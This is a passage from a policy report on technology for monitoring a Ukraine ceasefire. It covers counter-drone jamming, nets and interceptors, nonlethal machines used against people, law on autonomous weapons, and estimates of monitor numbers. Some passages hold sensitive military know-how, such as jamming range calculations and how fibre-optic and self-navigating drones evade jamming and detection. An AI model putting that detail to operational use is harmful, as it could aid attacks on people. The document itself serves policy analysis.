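Here *d*ₚ is the distance from the pilot's transmitter to the drone, *P*ₚ is that transmitter's power, *P*ⱼ is the jammer's power, and *k* is how many times stronger than the pilot's signal the noise has to be at the drone. Suppose *k* is 100, because the link was designed to resist interference, and the jammer has ten times the transmitter's power. If the drone is 8 kilometres from its pilot, the jammer can be up to about 2.5 kilometres from the drone and still stop it. At 2 kilometres from the pilot, that range falls to about 630 metres. Jamming therefore has the shortest range near the edge of the zone, where the pilot is likely to be close.

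Monitors could also jam the drone's video feed, but the jamming signal has to be strong at the pilot's receiver, which may be outside the zone.

Kemp proposes jamming only the intruder's channel, and only within set boundaries. Monitors can limit the jamming by aiming the antenna, reducing the power and switching off when the drone has gone. They can't make it stop at an exact boundary, because the signal weakens gradually with distance. The 2025 working-group paper calls for portable jammers with a range of 3 kilometres that cover at least six frequencies. The Secretariat wants equipment that doesn't disrupt the UN's own radios or local mobile phones, television and navigation aids. These aims conflict because other people may be using the extra frequencies a jammer covers.

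Jamming satellite navigation is a worse option for monitors. It can make an intruder drift or crash, but it can do the same to the monitors' own drones, even if they have reserved radio channels. A false navigation signal could steer the intruder to a safe landing place, but might also mislead other aircraft. Taking over the intruder's controls by hacking avoids these side effects, but works only against commercial models whose radio protocols the monitors know.

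Ukraine's results show that jamming can work well. *Three-tier system to defend against Russian drones built in Kherson region* (Ukrinform) describes an electronic "wall" that local authorities have built in the region, near the front line, which operates on 15 frequencies at once. Between 13 and 19 April 2026, Ukrainian forces there recorded 5,490 small attack drones and destroyed or suppressed 5,255 (96 per cent) with electronic warfare (the Odessa Journal).

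That figure comes from the defenders, and jamming may not be the only reason for it. London Loves Business' *How Kherson is building a 200km sky shield against Russia's drone lab* gives a similar rate for January to April, but attributes it to electronic warfare and mobile gun crews together. About 3,000 drones still got through in those four months, and drones destroyed at least 230 civilian vehicles in April alone.

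### Nets and interceptor drones

A gun or another drone can fire a net to entangle an unauthorised drone. The Secretariat recommends nets for towns, where bullets and explosives would endanger people, but gives no success rates. A captured drone is also more useful to monitors than a destroyed one, because its memory may show where it took off and its camera may have recorded the launch crew.

An interceptor drone chases the intruder and nets it, rams it or blows up beside it. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and more than 60 per cent of their missions succeeded, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 each. At a 60 per cent success rate, bringing down one target takes an average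 of 1.67 interceptors, which together cost about $5,000 to $8,300. Sending two at once would raise the chance of success to 84 per cent if their failures were unrelated.

That is cheap for stopping a Shahed, a long-range attack drone that costs Russia about $35,000, but expensive for stopping a quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars.

In February 2026 Ukraine's air force said that interceptor drones accounted for about 30 per cent of all the Russian drones it destroyed (Romanenko, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, 2026). For Shaheds alone, the share was 70 per cent in January, according to figures from *The Economist* in DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). Neither figure measures how often an interceptor hits its target, and Shaheds are much larger than the drones most likely to cause problems in a buffer zone.

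Ukraine's air defences as a whole intercept a higher share of drones, but they also use weapons that no ceasefire mission would have. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine often stops more than 85 per cent of long-range attack drones. Newer jet-powered models are harder to stop. In late October 2026, Ukraine was intercepting nearly 60 per cent of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, with help from F-16 and Mirage fighters (Murdoch, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*, 2026). In one week a month later, it stopped 77 per cent of jet drones, all but 255 of them, and 91 per cent of other drones (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026).

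Physical nets need no operator, power or radio channel. Ukraine has built 1,066 kilometres of anti-drone protection along its roads (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road*). In Kherson region, it costs about $40,000 a kilometre, and 207 kilometres were in place at the time of reporting (Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front*). The region's governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, told the Kherson outlet MOST that no drone had ever flown through the net tunnels, but that some fixed-wing Molniya drones had pierced nets at military sites and fallen on the road without reaching their targets. A net that protects a vehicle may therefore still leave an explosive on the road.

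Nets can protect a checkpoint or a patrol route, but they can't close off a zone, because drones can fly over them. As a last resort, Kemp suggests hanging bird-safe netting between tethered balloons along key sectors. A curtain 200 metres high and 10 kilometres long would expose two million square metres to the pull of the wind, so such a curtain makes sense only in a few places where drones fly low, such as a river crossing.

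### Which steps run without a person?

| Step | Equipment | Range or price | Can it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radio receivers, radar, microphones, cameras | 1,000 metres or more for a fixed UN system | Yes |
| Identification | Signature check, then a camera | 500 metres or more for a fixed UN system | Partly, since a person should check unknown drones |
| Warning | Alert, then a telephone call | Anywhere with a working line | The alert can, but the call can't |
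| Jamming | Handheld, vehicle-mounted or fixed jammer | $40,000 to $750,000 | Yes, if the rules allow it |
| Interception | Interceptor drone | $3,000 to $5,000 each | Partly, since a person usually chooses the target |
| Barrier | Nets over roads and posts | About $40,000 a kilometre | Yes |

The Secretariat's specification asks for both manual and automatic control of jammers and other countermeasures, so a commander could leave the whole response to software. Interceptors still depend on people. In combat trials in 2026, a Ukrainian interceptor called the Sting S shot down about ten Geran-4s and several faster Geran-5s. In many of these interceptions, operators used a system that lets them steer from hundreds of kilometres away, as InternetUA's *Український перехоплювач STING S успішно випробували проти реактивних "шахедів"* (2026) reports. Software is automating more of the work, and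 in June 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall presented an interceptor with artificial intelligence, according to RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали "довгий" дрон-перехоплювач P1-SUN Long з ШІ*.

Speed is the main argument for automation. Faster Russian drones can cut the time that Ukrainian gun crews have to react from about a minute to six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*), which is too short to telephone a liaison officer. But drones that fast are usually on their way to a distant city and would cross a 15-kilometre zone in under two minutes, so monitors can report them but have little hope of stopping them. With a slow quadcopter, there is normally time for a person to decide. Automatic jamming is easiest to justify when a drone is diving at a monitoring post, because a delay could get someone killed, while jamming the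 wrong drone would probably only mean losing it.

### What gets through

The listening posts can't detect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and the jammers can't stop them. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, and commands and pictures travel along the fibre instead of by radio. An empty radio log is therefore not proof that no drones flew.

In autumn 2025, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov observed that Russia was finishing tests of Molniya drones with such cables, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cable reduces the drone's range and the weight of explosive it can carry, but the drone could still hit targets up to 20 kilometres away. A pilot on one side of a 15-kilometre buffer zone could therefore hit targets on the other side.

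The same assessment quotes a Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv area, which found that Russian forces there still mostly used radio control because they lacked trained pilots. This shortage would matter much less during a ceasefire, when a side planning a violation might need only one good pilot. Kherson's 96 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well jamming would work against a deliberate violation. Prokudin has warned that fibre-optic drones are growing in number and said that no defence gives complete protection (Odessa Journal).

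A fibre-optic drone leaves its fibre on the ground after the flight, so monitors who find the end of a fresh fibre may be able to follow it back towards the pilot. Wind, mines and old fibres left in the fields from the war would make this difficult.

Onboard navigation can also make jamming ineffective. A drone can follow a stored route, or compare the ground below with a map, without receiving any signal. Jamming the pilot's link has no effect on a drone that flies without one, and jamming satellite navigation has little effect if the drone can navigate without it. Monitors then need a net or an interceptor to stop the drone.

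An intruder could also use one of the green lanes, since both armies would probably know which channels these were. The monitors couldn't jam that channel without cutting off their own drones, but they could keep a spare, move their drones to it and then jam the intruder's.

Swarms are hard to stop completely because no defence is perfect. If each drone has a 95 per cent chance of being stopped, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 gets through. The real chance may be higher, since a team with two interceptors ready can't chase 20 drones. Russia has also experimented with swarm tactics that confuse interceptors' targeting software, according to DroneXL.

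Bringing down a drone can also hurt people on the ground. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 300 metres while flying at 100 kilometres an hour will fall for almost eight seconds and land about 220 metres further on. It may also be carrying a live explosive. Monitors should therefore mark villages and roads on the system's map beforehand, and wait until a drone is over open ground before bringing it down, unless it is about to attack.

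### Who may bring a drone down?

Many missions could buy this equipment long before they had permission to use it. Most countries forbid civilians to operate jammers, and a civilian mission would need the host government's consent to transmit any radio signal. Bringing down an army's drone is more serious, because the army may call it an attack.

In October 2025, peacekeepers brought down an Israeli drone near Kfar Kila, the first the UN force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) had shot down (L'Orient Today's *Israeli drone shot down by UNIFIL*). UNIFIL (2025) called the action "necessary defensive countermeasures", while an Israeli spokesman said the peacekeepers had "deliberately fired" at a harmless drone, according to BBC's *UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon shoots down Israeli drone*. A radar track of the drone's height and approach could have helped to show whether it was a threat, but Israel would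 still have disagreed with Lebanon and the UN about whether it had a right to fly drones there.

The weakest mandate is passive detection. Monitors find drones, record them and contact the armies, but don't interfere. Both sides are more likely to accept this than any stronger mandate, and an error leads only to a mistaken report. But the drone can finish its flight, and a country may refuse to send monitors who have no protection from attack drones.

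A self-defence mandate also lets monitors jam or bring down a drone that threatens them. Kemp thinks a mission in Ukraine might need anti-drone guns and interceptors for this, even though it probably wouldn't have the authority to enforce the ban. The agreement has to define a threat in terms monitors can measure, such as a drone without a signature that comes within 300 metres of a patrol and keeps approaching after a warning. It should also say whether monitors may protect civilians, because otherwise they might have to let a drone attack a bus when they could have stopped it.

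With a full exclusion mandate, monitors could stop any unauthorised drone in the zone, including one only taking pictures. This would enforce the ban most fully, but it needs a large technical force along the whole line, and each drone the force brought down could start a dispute. If one army sent more drones than the other, the force would bring down more of that army's drones and might look biased even if it applied the rule fairly.

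The UN is moving cautiously towards equipping peacekeepers to defend themselves against drones. It issued guidelines on countering drones in July 2025, and in January 2026 its working group agreed to add counter-drone equipment to the manual that governs what countries can claim for equipping peacekeepers. The Secretariat had proposed standard payments for nine kinds of system, but the working group decided to treat each as a special case. Adding the equipment to the manual makes missions easier to equip but doesn't give them new authority to use force.

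At the start of a truce, two hostile armies would probably grant a third party no more than the right to self-defence. They could make that right more effective by agreeing in advance that a drone without a valid signature flies in the zone at its owner's risk, and that its loss is not an attack. An army that lost a drone could still complain, but it would first have to explain why the drone was there. Each army would also have to stop launches from its own side.

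## Should machines use nonlethal force against people?

Police forces and armies have machines that can deafen, dazzle, gas or bruise people from a distance. In the best-documented cases, a person decided when to fire. There is no public record of a ceasefire mission using a machine that fires on its own, so the evidence comes mostly from policing and border control. That evidence supports using automatic loudspeakers and warning lights, but not automatic weapons that cause pain or injury.

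### Devices already in use

The mildest device is a loudspeaker that sends sound in a narrow beam. It can carry a spoken warning several hundred metres or make a painfully loud noise at closer range. In 2021 Greek police mounted a manually operated one on a vehicle at the land border with Turkey to deter migrants.

Dazzling lights make it hard to see, aim or drive. In 2006, American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq began using green lasers, which they aimed themselves, to stop drivers they might otherwise have shot.

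In March 2018 Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters near the Gaza fence. The drones could reach people well beyond the range of a hand-thrown grenade. Operators flew them and decided when to release the gas.

In September 2022 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the Israeli army had installed a remotely operated launcher above a checkpoint in Hebron. The launcher could fire stun grenades, which make a loud bang and a flash, and sponge rounds, which have a soft tip and hit like a hard punch. The army said it was testing the launcher for dispersing crowds and would not fire live ammunition from it. Software from the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, could track a target, but a soldier chose the target and fired.

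Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, announced in June 2022 that it was developing a drone to give attackers in schools an electric shock. A human operator would have decided whether to fire. Most of the company's ethics board had already voted against even a limited police trial. Nine board members resigned after the announcement, and Axon paused the project.

A person also aims and fires the US military's heat ray, the Active Denial System. It sends out 95-gigahertz radio waves that warm the outer 0.4 millimetres of skin. People feel as if they are burning and move away. The military sent one to Afghanistan in 2010 but withdrew it without using it on anyone.

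The closest thing to these devices at a ceasefire line is a sentry gun that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with North Korea. It carried a machine gun, and early reports said it could also fire rubber bullets. Samsung said in 2010 that the gun could detect people automatically but not fire at them automatically. It belonged to one of the two armies, not to a ceasefire mission.

### The argument for putting a machine on the line

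Suppose people sometimes walk into a buffer zone at night, and the sentries facing it have live ammunition. The argument for replacing the sentries with machines runs as follows:

1. A machine has no life to defend, so it can wait and give several warnings, and its owner can accept its loss.
2. Nonlethal force makes mistakes reversible.
3. Nonlethal force is enough to turn back most of the people who come.
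4. Therefore a machine with nonlethal weapons can hold the line with fewer deaths than armed sentries.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar point about lethal robots in 2009. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, but designers don't have to make a robot's survival a priority.

The argument for letting machines use nonlethal force is most convincing if the machine would replace a minefield. A mine gives no warning, and nobody can switch it off when a child walks towards it. A launcher that broadcast three warnings before firing a sponge round would be a great improvement.

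An operator ten kilometres away is in no danger and can wait as long as a machine can. The fact that a machine has no life to defend is therefore a reason to move people away from the line, but it doesn't show that a machine should decide whether to use force. Speed is rarely a good reason to automate that decision, because someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to cover a kilometre.

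Automation would save staff, but a mission could get most of the saving by using sensors to alert an operator. Suppose 100 launchers each have two incidents a night, and each incident takes an operator five minutes. That is about 17 hours of work, which three operators could handle in a ten-hour night unless many incidents came at once.

### How reversible is the harm?

A spoken warning to the wrong person does almost no harm, but a sponge round or rubber bullet can injure them permanently. Rohini Haar and colleagues (2017) reviewed medical studies covering 1,984 people injured by such projectiles, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities. Strikes to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the disabilities. These figures don't give the risk from a single shot, because doctors are less likely to write about minor injuries.

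Tear gas kills far fewer people directly. In a companion review of 5,131 people with injuries from chemical irritants, Haar and colleagues found two deaths and 58 permanent disabilities. But gas can start a panic. In October 2022 Indonesian police fired tear gas in a football stadium in Malang, and 135 people died, most of them in the crush at the exits. A machine could release the right amount of gas in the right place and still cause such a disaster if it had no information about a locked gate.

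Distance matters a great deal for sound. Under ideal conditions, a loudspeaker that produces 150 decibels at one metre produces

*L* = 150 − 20 log₁₀ *d*

decibels at *d* metres. That is 110 decibels at 100 metres and 130 at 10 metres. American workplace guidelines would allow about a minute and a half a day at 110 decibels, but less than a second at 130. A child who ran towards the loudspeaker by mistake could therefore suffer hearing damage from a noise that was only unpleasant further back.

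Lasers can also injure people at close range, so some newer dazzlers measure the distance and cut their power automatically if anyone comes too close. This is a good use of automation, because the software can only prevent harm. Software in a launcher could similarly block a shot at a person's head, at someone lying on the ground, or into a dense crowd, even after an operator had pressed the button.

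The heat ray has the best safety record. In more than 11,000 test exposures, two people needed medical treatment for injuries. But the volunteers were adults who knew what would happen and could step out of the beam. A frightened family in a crowd or a wounded man who can't walk might not be able to escape it.

Children also complicate the decision to fire. They breathe faster than adults and closer to the ground, where tear gas tends to collect. A sponge round aimed at an adult's stomach may hit a child in the face. Thermal cameras can estimate a person's height, but a system relying on that estimate may mistake a crouching soldier for a child or a teenager for a soldier.

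Many people in a buffer zone would also have done nothing wrong. If 95 of every 100 people who enter are farmers or lost villagers and the other five are soldiers, a machine that fires at everyone will hurt 19 civilians for every soldier.

### More force for the same result

People are tempted to use a weapon often when it seems harmless. Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger (2018) studied what happened after Chicago's police gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010. Officers used Tasers much more, but at first they seldom used them in place of other force. Retraining later led officers to make that substitution more often, and fewer officers got hurt. But the number of civilians injured did not change, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

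Israeli forces had tear-gas drones throughout the 2018 protests at the Gaza fence, but a UN commission of inquiry found that Israeli soldiers killed 183 protesters with live ammunition between 30 March and the end of the year. Israel rejected the commission's findings and said its soldiers were defending the border. The drones may have prevented some shootings, but they did not replace live fire.

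Whether nonlethal machines save lives depends on how much live fire they replace. Suppose soldiers at a ceasefire line shoot 20 intruders a year, and six of them die. If machines then use nonlethal force 2,000 times a year and one use in 1,000 is fatal, they kill two people a year.

| What the soldiers do | Deaths from live fire | Deaths from machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot 20 people a year, with no machines | 6 | 0 | 6 |
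| Stop shooting | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shoot half as many people | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shoot as many people as before | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The machines save lives only if they prevent at least seven of the 20 shootings. If one use in 100 causes a permanent injury, they will injure 20 people a year, however many shootings they prevent. These numbers are invented, but a mission could collect real ones. It would need to count every use of force, including those that hurt nobody, and the army's shootings before and after the machines were installed.

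### Soldiers with rifles

Nonlethal weapons work best on unarmed people, but soldiers are the people most likely to restart a war. A sponge round is effective to about 50 metres and a rifle to several hundred, so a soldier can destroy the launcher from well outside its range. Earplugs reduce the effect of noise, and a gas mask protects against tear gas. If soldiers bring a bulldozer, as the Turkish Cypriots did at Pyla in 2023, they can push the machine aside.

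Escalation is a worse risk than losing a launcher. Soldiers 300 metres away in the dark may mistake the flash and bang of a stun grenade for an attack and respond with mortars. If no one ordered the machine to fire, the liaison officer who takes the angry call will not know why it did. One side could also send civilians towards the launcher, film the result and accuse the mission of attacking them.

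Against soldiers, the machine is therefore most useful for warning them, lighting them up and recording them. A loud warning that this is the buffer zone and that both commands have been told may turn back a lost patrol, but a sponge round is unlikely to stop one that is there deliberately.

### Does it matter who decides?

Some objections would remain even if the machines hurt fewer people. Under human rights law, whoever uses force has to judge whether it is necessary against this person at this moment. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* treats this as a duty to "individuate" force. A machine applies a rule that someone wrote in advance for a whole category of people, such as "anyone who keeps walking after three warnings". That rule fits a soldier testing the line but not a deaf farmer or a mother looking for her son.

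Defenders of automation can reply that human guards also judge badly, especially when tired or angry, and that a sponge round hurts just as much when a person fires it. They can add that machines keep better records. In February 2007 Romanian police serving with the UN mission in Kosovo killed two demonstrators in Pristina with rubber bullets that were past their expiry date. Investigators could not establish which officers had fired the fatal shots, which launcher logs would have quickly shown.

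Keeping a record is a good reason to use remote launchers with logs, but it doesn't require automatic firing, because a log can also record an operator's decision. If a launcher fired automatically, the log would identify the machine, but investigators would still have to decide whether to blame the programmer, the commander who switched it on or the mission that approved the firing rule. The person on the ground would also lose the chance to raise their hands and shout an explanation to someone who could understand it.

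### What the law allows

Different rules apply to police work and to war, and a ceasefire can involve both. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) call on police to try nonviolent means first and use force only when those won't work. The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance calls nonlethal weapons "less-lethal", because any of them can kill. It says police should generally fire impact projectiles only at the lower body of a violent person who poses an imminent threat of injury. Someone who merely walks into a forbidden strip poses no such threat, so a launcher that fires at everyone who crosses a line would not meet this standard.

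The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement. A mission with police powers could perhaps use it against a riot in the buffer zone. Using it on soldiers who cross the line would probably be illegal. It would also be dangerous, because troops who see a drone release gas can't immediately tell tear gas from something deadlier, and they may expect an assault to follow. In Ukraine, Russian drones have dropped tear-gas grenades on trenches to force soldiers into the open, where other weapons can kill them.

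A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't ban dazzlers, but it requires armies to take all feasible precautions against blinding people with any laser.

US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers nonlethal as well as lethal force. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. Weapons that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt, so an automatic jammer aimed at a drone doesn't need this approval, but an automatic heat ray aimed at people does. The policy also leaves some judgements to the operator, and Sari (2026) points out that it defines an operator as a person.

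### Do the UN talks cover nonlethal machines?

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) cover some nonlethal systems, though mostly unintentionally. Governments hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the laser protocol, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has drafted possible rules.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* covered any weapon that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator, even if it was used only to injure people. According to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), the chair had removed a passage defining "lethal".

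The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, is narrower. It describes a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the chair explains that this depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a system's purpose or main function.

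On this reading, the definition would cover an automatic launcher that can fire live rounds, even when it is loaded with sponge rounds. A launcher that can fire only sponge rounds is harder to classify, since these sometimes kill. The definition almost certainly excludes loudspeakers and warning lights.

The definition could also affect a mission's sensors. EJIL: Talk! argues that parts of a network may count as weapon components simply because they can help choose a target. If a mission connected its cameras to an armed launcher, the cameras might need legal review as part of a weapon, and soldiers would have a better excuse to shoot at them.

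The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warns that such weapons could spread to law enforcement, where they would probably break the rule that force must be a last resort. That rule also applies to nonlethal force, but the ICRC's proposed wording covers only LAWS, so it would exclude whatever the UN definition excludes. The ICRC's own position paper (ICRC, 2026) uses a broader definition that doesn't require the weapon to be lethal.

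In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the viewpoint of a group that wants a treaty. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

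The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Fihn of Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published a new call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, 2026).

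Ceasefire negotiators can write a stricter rule in the meantime. It could let software give warnings and block unsafe shots, but require a named person to approve each use of force against people. Unlike the UN definition, this rule would apply whether or not the weapon can kill.

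## What would a monitoring system for Ukraine need?

A monitoring system for Ukraine would have to cover more ground than any earlier ceasefire mission. Charap and colleagues measured about 1,100 kilometres of active front in 2025. They added about 2,100 kilometres of Ukraine's northern borders with Russia and Belarus, because both sides have attacked across them, and rounded the total to 3,300 kilometres. By comparison, the Korean armistice line is about 250 kilometres long.

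The total depends on how closely the measurement follows each bend in the border. At a resolution of 5 kilometres, the total falls to about 2,500 kilometres, which would cut any estimate based on length by a quarter.

### How many monitors?

Charap and colleagues estimated how many peacekeepers Ukraine would need by multiplying the number per kilometre at earlier missions by 3,300 kilometres. Cyprus had 12,000 peacekeepers in 1964 and has a buffer zone 180 kilometres long. That is 67 per kilometre, which gives 220,000 for Ukraine, about twice the number of UN peacekeepers serving worldwide in 2025. Lebanon had 15,000 for a line of 120 kilometres after the 2006 war, or 125 per kilometre, which gives 412,500 for Ukraine. A third estimate, of 330,000, starts from a 2016 calculation that the much shorter front in eastern Ukraine would need 50,000.

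The RAND team presents these figures as illustrations and warns that they could "drastically overestimate" the number of monitors, partly because peacekeepers are armed troops who do much more than watch a line. The Cyprus ratio is especially doubtful because the troops in 1964 were spread across the whole island, and the coast-to-coast buffer zone dates from 1974. The same method gives a far lower figure if it uses the 860 soldiers left after the UN cut the force in 2005.

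| Mission used for comparison | People per km | For 1,100 km | For 3,300 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon after 2006 | 125 | 137,500 | 412,500 |
| Eastern Ukraine, 2016 estimate | 100 | 110,000 | 330,000 |
| Cyprus, 1964 | 67 | 73,000 | 220,000 |
| Cyprus, 2005 | 4.8 | 5,300 | 15,800 |
| SMM, 2021 | 1.4 | 1,500 | 4,600 |

The highest figure is about 90 times the lowest, so the method mainly shows how much missions differ. The 4,600 monitors in the last row might not be enough, since the SMM needed machines to watch its own, much shorter line at night.

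A mission also has fewer people watching at any moment than it has on staff. Suppose a mission has 15,000 people, half of them are on leave or in support jobs, and the rest work in three shifts. Only 2,500 would be on duty at once, or about two per kilometre of the active front. A mission of 50,000 would have about eight. Many monitors couldn't safely leave the road, because mines and unexploded shells may contaminate 23 per cent of Ukraine's land, according to a UN estimate cited by Charap and colleagues.

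### A rough count of drones

Drones could do part of this work, but watching the whole front continuously would take a large fleet. If each drone covers 10 kilometres, the 1,100-kilometre front would need 110 in the air at all times. The mission would need 330 in total, so that for each drone in the air, another is being prepared and a third is under repair. At the same spacing, the northern borders would need another 630.

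Even then, each drone would have to watch 150 square kilometres, a 10-kilometre stretch of a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. If the camera covers a strip one kilometre wide and the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour, one sweep takes two and a half hours. A truck in the open for 20 minutes has only about a 13 per cent chance of being seen. Radar on the drone or sensors on the ground could improve the odds by showing the crew where to look.

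How long each drone can fly matters as much as how many there are. Keeping 110 in the air around the clock would take 5,280 flights a day with quadcopters that fly for half an hour, but only 132 with drones that can fly for 20 hours.

The SMM's contractor used a pilot, a sensor operator and an engineer for each long-range drone. At that rate, 110 stations would need 330 people on duty at all times. Filling one post for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the mission would need nearly 1,400 people to operate the drones. That total excludes holiday cover and staff to analyse the pictures.

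The mission would also lose drones. At 132 flights a day, the fleet would make about 48,000 flights a year. If one flight in 1,000 ended in a loss, the mission would lose 48 drones a year. At one in 200, it would lose 241, almost three-quarters of the fleet.

Spare aircraft can replace those losses, but they can't help with bad weather, because fog or ice grounds every drone on the same stretch of front. If the weather is too bad to fly 20 per cent of the time, drone coverage can't exceed 80 per cent, however many drones the mission owns. Because an army could wait for fog before violating the ceasefire, the mission also needs seismometers, microphones and ground radar, which keep working when drones can't fly.

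To limit the damage from jamming, Charap and colleagues suggest that monitors tell both armies in advance about flights by their larger drones, so that nobody could call interference an accident. They also suggest flying often enough that losing one flight leaves only a small gap in coverage, and equipping some drones to resist jamming and record where it comes from. Map-matching navigation also helps, although older systems that compare only the height of the ground work badly over the flat steppe. Some Ukrainian drones use software called Eagle Eyes, which compares live video with a map instead.

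### Forest, marsh, steppe, river and coast

The RAND plan varies the equipment to suit the terrain. Much of the northern border runs through Polesia, a region of marsh and forest where ground sensors are hard to install and trees block their view. Charap and colleagues would therefore use tethered balloons there, as well as satellites, to watch for a build-up of troops. Neither would reliably spot a small patrol under the trees, but the view from above improves in late autumn, when many trees lose their leaves.

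The same border includes the exclusion zone around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where radiation prevents a mission from building permanent living quarters. The plan would use short- and medium-range drones and ground robots with cameras and radiation sensors.

Farther south and east, the land is mostly open steppe, much of it farmed. Under the plan, long-range drones would watch the worst stretches of the front day and night, and smaller ones would check minefields and places with frequent shooting. Balloons would carry counter-battery radars. In towns, fixed cameras, microphones and balloons would be preferred to drones.

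The front follows the Dnipro River from the city of Zaporizhzhia to the Black Sea. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023 drained the reservoir behind it and left part of the river too shallow for ordinary ships. Melting snow flooded much of the exposed riverbed in spring 2024, so a camera installed on dry ground there in autumn could be underwater by April.

Charap and colleagues suggest anchoring bright buoys in the river to mark the boundary and warn boats that come too close. The buoys would carry cameras, radar, lights and loudspeakers. They cite Estonia, which marks its river border with Russia with buoys. But Russian border guards removed some of those buoys in May 2024. Cameras on the buoys might at least have recorded who took them.

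At sea, the plan combines balloons tethered on the shore, buoys in shallow water and uncrewed boats farther out. The amount of equipment depends heavily on how much of the sea the agreement covers. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, but the zone in which a country controls fishing can extend up to 370 kilometres.

All the recordings would go to a fusion centre. Charap and colleagues recommend testing its software by having monitors imitate violations and counting how many the software detects. This would give both armies a measured error rate for conditions in Ukraine.

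### Where the Geneva plan differs

Kemp draws on the RAND plan and also recommends several layers of sensors. The RAND plan calls for a "persistent and pervasive presence" along the whole line, but Kemp doubts that monitors can watch every kilometre and suggests that some sectors, apparently including the northern borders, may not need third-party monitoring. Leaving those sectors out would save a lot of equipment, but Ukraine would have to rely on its own and its allies' intelligence for warning of another attack from Belarus.

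They also disagree about uncrewed boats. Kemp points out that Ukraine has used them to attack Russian ships, so both sides would be suspicious of any that came near. Coastal radar, which can have a range of 180 to 200 kilometres, would avoid much of this problem because it stays on land.

A more important disagreement is about jammers. Kemp wants the armies to pull theirs back as one of the first steps. Charap and colleagues expect this to be hard early in a truce, because soldiers rely on jamming to protect them from attack drones. Both points are reasonable, since drones can't monitor the truce well until the jammers are pulled back, and the armies may not do that until they trust the truce. The armies could start with a short stretch of the front, where each side would risk less.

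Kemp's other first steps fit this approach. Before anyone chooses equipment, the two sides would discuss what needs monitoring and why. They would clear mines with machines helping, and test the technology at local ceasefires or around nuclear power stations. Meanwhile, the UN and the OSCE could start working out what equipment and operators they would need.

### The short truces of 2026

The IAEA had already arranged several local truces between Russia and Ukraine so that engineers could repair power lines to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, including one in January 2026. Later that month, President Trump said Russia's President Putin had agreed not to strike Kyiv for a week during severe cold. Officials gave different dates for the week, and heavy strikes resumed in early February. Most attempts at a broader truce had failed or quickly collapsed (Naharnet's *Aid mission set to enter Oleshky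 as localized Russia-Ukraine truce holds* (2026)).

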